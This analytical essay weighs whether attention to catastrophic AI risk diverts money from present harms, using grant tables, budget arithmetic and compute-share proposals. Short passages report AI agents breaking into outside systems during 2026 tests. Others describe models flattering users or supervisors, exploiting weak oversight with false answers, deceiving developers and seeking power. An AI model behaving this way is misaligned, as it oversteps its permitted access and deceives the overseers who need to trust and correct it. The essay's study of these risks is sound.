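The critics' best example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, a publicly funded body that stopped focusing on one present harm but kept working on catastrophic risks. It opened in November 2023 and grew out of a taskforce for which the government had set aside an initial £100 million. Its early plans for testing models covered effects on society as well as dangerous misuse and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute continued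 its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

However, the same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. The remit shifted more from social justice to security than from present harms to future risks. Politics is a likely cause. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. That June, the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If concern about catastrophe had been displacing concern about bias, one would expect governments to have kept the word "safety".

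The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that concern about future risks draws the general public's attention away from present harms, and it only weakly supports the claim for American legislators. The claim is plausible for particular institutions with narrow remits. Counts of published papers don't clearly show that research on future risks has displaced research on present harms.

### Who gave money to whom

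If donors had moved their money to future risks, organisations working on present harms should have had more trouble raising money after the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues say that funding for this work continued, and grants from two large American foundations support this. The table compares grants to three organisations before and after the start of 2023, the year of the pause letter. Two of them, the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People, campaign against bias in AI.

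| Donor and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Change in yearly amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000 to $175,000 |

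All three yearly amounts rose. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but gave no timetable. They announced it on the opening day of the UK's AI Safety Summit, which focused on catastrophic risks. All kinds of publicity about AI may have helped both sides raise money.

This is a small and early sample. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, and MacArthur may have decided on its 2023 grant before extinction risk became a big news story. The recipients might have received more if extinction had never come up. Funding social justice is also part of Ford's and MacArthur's missions, so they were among the donors least likely to switch to future risks.

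Funding for work on future risks is easier to find than evidence that it was diverted from work on present harms. The Musk Foundation, the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor, gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk is the closest example of a single funder who both supported work on future risks and cut a team working on present harms. But the donation came the year before he bought Twitter, so savings from Twitter's layoffs can't have funded it.

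Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest donor to research on catastrophic AI risk in these years, and its grants were much bigger than those in the table. If it had cared less about AI catastrophe, it might well have spent the money on its other main causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. There is no particular reason to expect that it would have funded research on biased hiring software. A large gap in funding between research on future risks and research on present harms therefore does not by itself show that one took money from the other.

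### Inside one safety budget

The usual replies to the critics are much weaker inside a company. The claim that budgets aren't fixed may be true of philanthropy as a whole, or of the AI industry over five years, but it may be false for a head of safety who has to stay within this year's budget.

The invented company from the discussion of headcounts spends $60 million on alignment researchers, $60 million on safeguards staff and $30 million on contracted reviewers. With the total fixed at $150 million, each additional alignment researcher, at $1 million a year, costs as much as 33 reviewers. Spending on present users can fall even when the total grows. If an alarming incident persuades the board to raise the total to $165 million, and alignment's part grows to $90 million, that leaves $75 million for safeguards staff and reviewers, down from $90 million.

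Even if concern spreads from one risk to another, that doesn't mean spending will. A director who reads about AI-designed pathogens may well become more worried about fraud too, but she might reasonably put all the new money into blocking requests about pathogens and none into fraud investigators. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test this, because they measured people's opinions of risk and didn't ask participants to allocate money.

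Support for rules on present harms doesn't determine how a company divides its budget either. An alignment researcher can sincerely want more moderators and still ask for ten more alignment colleagues. If the company pays for those hires from a fixed total, it has less left to spend on moderators, whatever the researcher thinks about content moderation.

Crowding out could happen this way only if a company funded alignment, safeguards and outsourced review from a single budget, and no AI developer is known to have published a budget that covers all three. Content review may be paid for from an operations budget that the head of research never sees. Companies can also find staff elsewhere when they want to, as Anthropic did when it moved product engineers to security work.

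Concern about future risks probably didn't draw money away from present harms at the social platforms that made the largest cuts, because they had little or no long-term safety research to pay for. Outside companies, nobody has traced a grant or a public budget from one cause to the other, with the partial exception of the British institute. Concern about future risks may have diverted money at AI developers that pay for both kinds of work, but this is unproven. OpenAI's reorganisation of late 2023 is the first place to look for evidence.

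### Catastrophe as a cover story

Critics still argue that talk of future risks provides cover for present harms, which could be true even if no money has moved. In September 2026, MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* described Gebru's view that the apocalyptic story is a smokescreen and that politicians write bills based on companies' press releases.

When X, TikTok and Meta cut trust and safety staff, they explained the cuts by talking about automation, centralisation and quality, not future risk. A company using future risk as cover would presumably have mentioned its work on it. Musk spoke publicly about future AI soon after cutting Twitter's staff, but he doesn't seem to have offered it as a reason for the cuts. Bender and Hanna themselves place the blame elsewhere in their 2025 book. According to a review of the book, net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025), they say that "boosters",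 who expect AI to bring enormous benefits, rail against trust and safety teams, while "doomers" promote safety research built on fake scenarios.

Lobbying supports the critics' argument better than layoffs do. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an opinion piece from October 2026, attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. Under the draft, regulators would intervene if a model threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would fall far below that threshold, as would a tool that rejected disabled job applicants.

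Zeteo unfairly treats the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. A law about catastrophes doesn't legalise smaller harms, and families can still sue, as Megan Garcia did after her son's death. The threshold would be more troubling if Congress also cancelled broader state laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, because it would be replacing rules that affect companies now with rules that may never apply. MacCleery reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

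Others doubt that warnings help companies at all. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that researchers' warnings in 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and that as marketing this would be "a massive failure". This is a good reply to the claim that frightened employees are secretly advertising. It applies less well to companies' official statements, which executives and lawyers can word to suggest that their AI is very powerful without inviting a pause. Governments were also much further from imposing a pause in 2023, when critics first made the accusation.

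It is therefore credible that some companies might use the debate about catastrophe as cover in their lobbying, but there is little evidence that this explains the trust and safety cuts. Proving that it does would take internal messages in which executives discussed future risk as a way of avoiding rules on present harms. The employ​ees' accounts and leaked recordings that have come out so far mostly show executives who wanted to cut costs or launch products sooner.

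## When does one piece of work serve both, and when must a company choose?

Much of what an AI developer does to stop misuse both protects present users and reduces catastrophic risk, so cutting it hurts both goals. The company has to choose between kinds of work that serve only one goal, such as moderation by Bulgarian speakers and research on AI systems that don't exist yet. That choice should depend on how good the evidence is that the research would help prevent a catastrophe, and on what the company owes its current users. Researchers have proposed reserving a fixed minimum share of resources for safety, but this would only stop product development from taking resources from safety research and would not protect moderators from cuts.

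### Work that serves both

A developer can use largely the same monitoring system to find people who use a chatbot for fraud and people who want to make a nerve agent. Suppose the shared system costs $20 million a year, and each kind of harm adds $2 million for specialists and a classifier. Covering fraud alone would cost $22 million, and covering both would cost only $24 million. If the company shut down the shared system to save money, it would lose both kinds of protection.

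The harms can also have a common cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. Developers can address both harms by removing such material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening what users type and what the model answers.

Once the classifiers are running, the work overlaps less, because two teams that share software can still compete for the people who check its output. Suppose that 100 million conversations include 100,000 cases of harassment and 10 attempts to design a pathogen. The company has a classifier for each problem, which catches 99% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. Each classifier then raises about 100,000 false alarms. About half of the harassment flags are right, but only one pathogen flag in 10,000 is. The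 company may still want people to read all the pathogen flags, because a single missed case could be so serious. While the reviewers do that, they can't check the harassment flags.

Research on flattery serves both purposes for a different reason. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to give users the answers they want. This is dangerous now for a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him and asks a chatbot to confirm it. It could be dangerous later if a model used in safety testing reports that a new system is fine because its supervisors hope to launch it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that more capable systems can better exploit weak oversight, for example with false but convincing answers.

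A simple experiment is relevant to both dangers. A researcher asks a model questions with known answers, tells it that she disagrees, and counts how often it abandons a correct answer. If a change in training lowers that number, users with false beliefs should benefit straight away. The supervisors of a much stronger model are less certain to benefit, because that model might keep its answers when people openly disagree but still flatter them in ways the test doesn't detect.

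Tests for manipulation can also serve both purposes. A company could use them to check whether its chatbot talks lonely people into buying things and whether a future system could win over officials who are supposed to control it.

Roytburg and Miller see common ground in two more pairs of topics. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study models' internal workings both face systems that nobody can fully explain. Accountability and scalable oversight both require people to supervise complex systems reliably. However, results from one field may not transfer to the other. A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm needs to know what would have changed the decision and how to challenge it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that such an explanation needn't be complete enough to help anyone improve the model.

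### Work that serves one purpose

To help sort the work, a company can ask whether it would still want a given piece if there were no catastrophic risk, and then whether it would if there were no present harms.

| Work | Useful without catastrophic risk? | Useful without present harms? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Research on flattery | Yes | Yes |
| Security around AI agents under test | Yes | Yes |
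| Reviewers for less widely spoken languages | Yes | Barely |
| Support for victims of abuse | Yes | No |
| Research on systems not yet built | Barely | Yes |

A Bulgarian-speaking reviewer recognises insults and threats that a classifier trained mostly on English would miss. Her decisions might later help to train a better classifier, but they have almost no bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system. Victim support is even more specific. A woman whose former partner has posted fake nude pictures of her may need someone at the company to find the copies, preserve evidence for the police and restore her hijacked account. This work takes hours for each person, and a breakthrough in alignment research wouldn't shorten it.

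At the other extreme, a researcher might study how to get useful work out of an AI system that is trying to deceive its developers, or whether systems with long-term goals tend to seek power. If such systems never arrive, most of this work will have been wasted. Experiments on current models can inform the research, but only if future systems are similar enough. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, for example, that methods for reading the internal workings of transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, might not work on another design.

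### The agent incidents of 2026

Security around AI agents would have been harder to place in that table a few years ago. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that future AI systems might exploit security flaws and escape human control as computer worms do. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, which gave the people who ran those systems an immediate security problem, however researchers classify the risk.

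After an incident like this, staff must find out what the agent reached, cut its network access, cancel any passwords it obtained, preserve the logs and tell the owners of the affected systems. They must then repair the test environment and decide when to resume testing. Much of this work resembles the response to an ordinary hacker and needs security engineers, such as those Anthropic had temporarily moved from product work that spring. Alignment researchers are more useful for working out why the model did it and whether it would do it again.

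*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) helps explain why the labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit these incidents badly. It argues that each label combines several questions, including when a problem arises, what kind of AI causes it and how severe it is. The break-ins were already happening and involved very capable systems, but they did far less damage than a catastrophe would.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since a break-in during a test falls far short of a permanent loss of control. A company that has just had such an incident has an obvious reason to pay for better containment and monitoring, but not necessarily for mathematical research on power-seeking.

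### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would define AI safety as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They argue that the field will do better if it ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent than if it considers only catastrophes, because the narrower rule excludes some useful projects in advance. They also think researchers who study catastrophes and those who study social harms have a lot to teach each other. If AI permanently destroyed democracy, for example, that would be a larger version of the political manipulation that social researchers already study. They recommend that AI developers combine their ethics and safety teams, and that funders consider projects whose authors never mention catastrophe.

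The case for keeping catastrophic risk separate is older. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine how 29 research directions might affect human survival. They concentrate on extinction partly because it is a concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid, which keeps technical discussions focused. They also quote an argument that extinction risk is a market failure. A company that reduces the risk pays the whole cost, but everyone on Earth benefits, so the company will tend to spend too little.

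Critch and Krueger's other main concern is that a method which makes current AI safe might stop working on more powerful systems and leave developers with a false sense of security. Someone therefore has to check whether methods will carry over, and a team judged only on present harms has little reason to do so. But they also say that most research relevant to human survival is relevant to smaller problems too, and they welcome this. Krueger later co-wrote the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which says that dealing with present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or".

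The market-failure argument also applies to some present harms. A social network earns little from Bulgarian speakers, and a person in a deepfake may not be a customer, so the company has little commercial reason to protect either. The concern that methods may stop working is a better reason to treat catastrophic risk separately, though a combined team could assign someone to test for this.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that research on catastrophes would lose out under their broad definition. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. This holds only if managers can compare the projects fairly. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that research on existing systems is much easier to assess, so a manager who needs results by December may prefer it even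 when its expected benefit is smaller. A separate budget guards against that bias, but it also lets weak projects keep their funding because they mention catastrophe.

Merging the teams has risks too. A company could announce that ethics and safety now belong together and use the reorganisation to shrink both.

Even the broad definition leaves out most of what trust and safety teams do. It covers harm from AI systems, so it doesn't obviously include a threat that one student posts about another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also treat justice for people AI has already harmed as mainly a separate goal from preventing harm, which would put much of victim support outside the field. Researchers could adopt their definition without improving the position of moderators at X or TikTok.

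### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose a company has $10 million a year left to spend. It could hire reviewers and victim-support staff, who would prevent 100 grave injuries a year. Or it could fund research that slightly lowers the yearly chance of an event that would gravely injure one million people.

If the research lowers that chance by *d*, it prevents 1,000,000 × *d* injuries a year on average. The two options are equal when

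1,000,000 × *d* = 100, so *d* = 1/10,000.

The research therefore has to lower the yearly chance by more than 1 in 10,000, for instance from 1% to below 0.99%, to prevent more injuries on average than the reviewers would. The company will find it extremely hard to tell whether the research has achieved such a small reduction. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens either way, and it would take more than a million years of records to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.99% risk reliably. The managers therefore have to rely on experiments, expert judgement and the claims of the people asking for the money.

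Suppose they believe the research will lower the yearly chance by 1 in 2,000 if it succeeds, and have no effect if it fails. A success would prevent 500 injuries a year on average.

| Chance that the research works | Average injuries prevented a year | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | Reviewers and victim support |
| 20% | 100 | Equal |
| 30% | 150 | Research |

The decision now depends on whether the chance of success is nearer 10% or 30%, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much. The research might also do harm, either by creating the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger worry about or by helping the company build powerful systems sooner. If the research has a 25% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 2,000 and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount, it prevents 75 injuries on average, and the reviewers are the better choice.

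The figure for the reviewers is uncertain too. If they would prevent only 20 injuries, the research would need to lower the risk by just 1 in 50,000 to match them. The company can at least check this estimate by hiring reviewers for some languages before others and comparing what happens to users.

The choice also depends on how much the company has already spent. The first $10 million for reviewers might prevent 100 injuries and the next $10 million only 40, because the first reviewers dealt with the worst cases. The break-even reduction for the second $10 million is then 1 in 25,000. A company with a large team in either moderation or alignment and almost no one in the other could reasonably hire for the smaller team.

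So far every injury has counted equally, but a company has duties to its users that it doesn't have to everyone, because it invited them to use the product and earns money from them. If its managers give an injury to a present user twice the weight of an injury in a possible future event, the research has to lower the risk by 2 in 10,000 to break even. They might instead decide that some protection is compulsory, such as answering every report of a violent threat within a day. If that costs $4 million, they should spend it however promising the research looks, and use the break-even calculation only for the remaining $6 million.

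A duty to users doesn't always favour work on present harms, though. If the company is building the system that might cause the catastrophe, it also has a duty to the million people it is putting at risk. A foundation choosing between the same two grants would have neither duty and would only need to compare the averages.

The calculation becomes less useful as the imagined disaster grows. If it would kill all eight billion people, and each death counts only as much as one grave injury, the break-even reduction in risk is 1 in 80 million. No experiment could distinguish a reduction that small from zero. The managers' decision would then depend almost entirely on whether they are willing to act on tiny, unverifiable probabilities. Acting on such probabilities is a large part of what critics of long-term safety research object to.

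### Minimum shares for safety

Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 signatories, who include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They justify asking for a third by pointing to the scale of the risks, but they don't calculate the figure.

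The proposed third of R&D spending covers a wide range of work. It includes overseeing systems that are more capable than their supervisors, testing for dangerous abilities and understanding how models work. It also includes reducing bias, representing the values of the different populations that AI affects, and defending against large-scale influence campaigns. The proposal therefore wouldn't force a company to choose future risks over present harms, but a company could still spend the entire third on alignment. And because the proposal applies only to R&D, a company could comply in full and dismiss all its moderators.

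A newer proposal would set minimum shares of computing power. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several ways of doing so. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once regulators had learned how to enforce it.

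The main difficulty is that a company could call almost anything safety research. AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then be paying for work that benefits its competitors. But strict publication rules could make the safety research worse, because a company might keep its newest models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them.

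AI Futures Project states that its post focuses on existential risk, and the proposal is much weaker as protection for present users. The 70% would produce more answers for customers, giving safeguards staff more conversations to monitor, yet the proposal sets no minimum for safeguards. The group's preferred long-term plan has a similar gap. It would replace fixed shares with a limit on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by independent assessors. Companies could then spend money on whatever reduced that risk most, and a chatbot that encouraged a few users to harm themselves would barely affect the assessment.

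Neither proposal is in force. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't require them to devote any compute to safety research, according to Gan.

### What Gan's model can and can't settle

Gan's model of where extra safety compute should come from starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions, though Gan compares them with Anthropic's accounts and one-week estimate of safety compute. They make it easy to compare the two proposals. The table applies the one-third rule to compute, although Bengio and colleagues wrote about budgets.

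| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of all research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| One-third rule | 37% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's full minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |

The AI Futures Project plan is much more drastic than its 25% suggests, because it also removes nine-tenths of the compute for capability research.

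In Gan's model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without taking too much service away from customers or delaying new AI for too long. With the starting split of compute, the chance of catastrophe is 75% over an 18-month period of rapid progress. Gan took that figure from an example by AI Futures Project and did not estimate it. Moving enough compute from customers to raise safety research's share from 5% to 14.8% lowers the chance to about 58%. Doing more of the safety research early in the period lowers it to about 51%, with the same loss of service.

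The best source of the extra compute depends partly on how much capability research the company already does. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. With those figures, the best source in the model is capability research.

The model can't show how to divide money between future risks and present harms, because the only harm it counts is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its customers want more and better answers, and they lose some service when they lose compute, but nobody in the model is defrauded, harassed or encouraged to commit suicide. To compare the two kinds of harm, Gan would have to add injuries to present users and estimate how much classifiers, reviewers and victim support reduce them.
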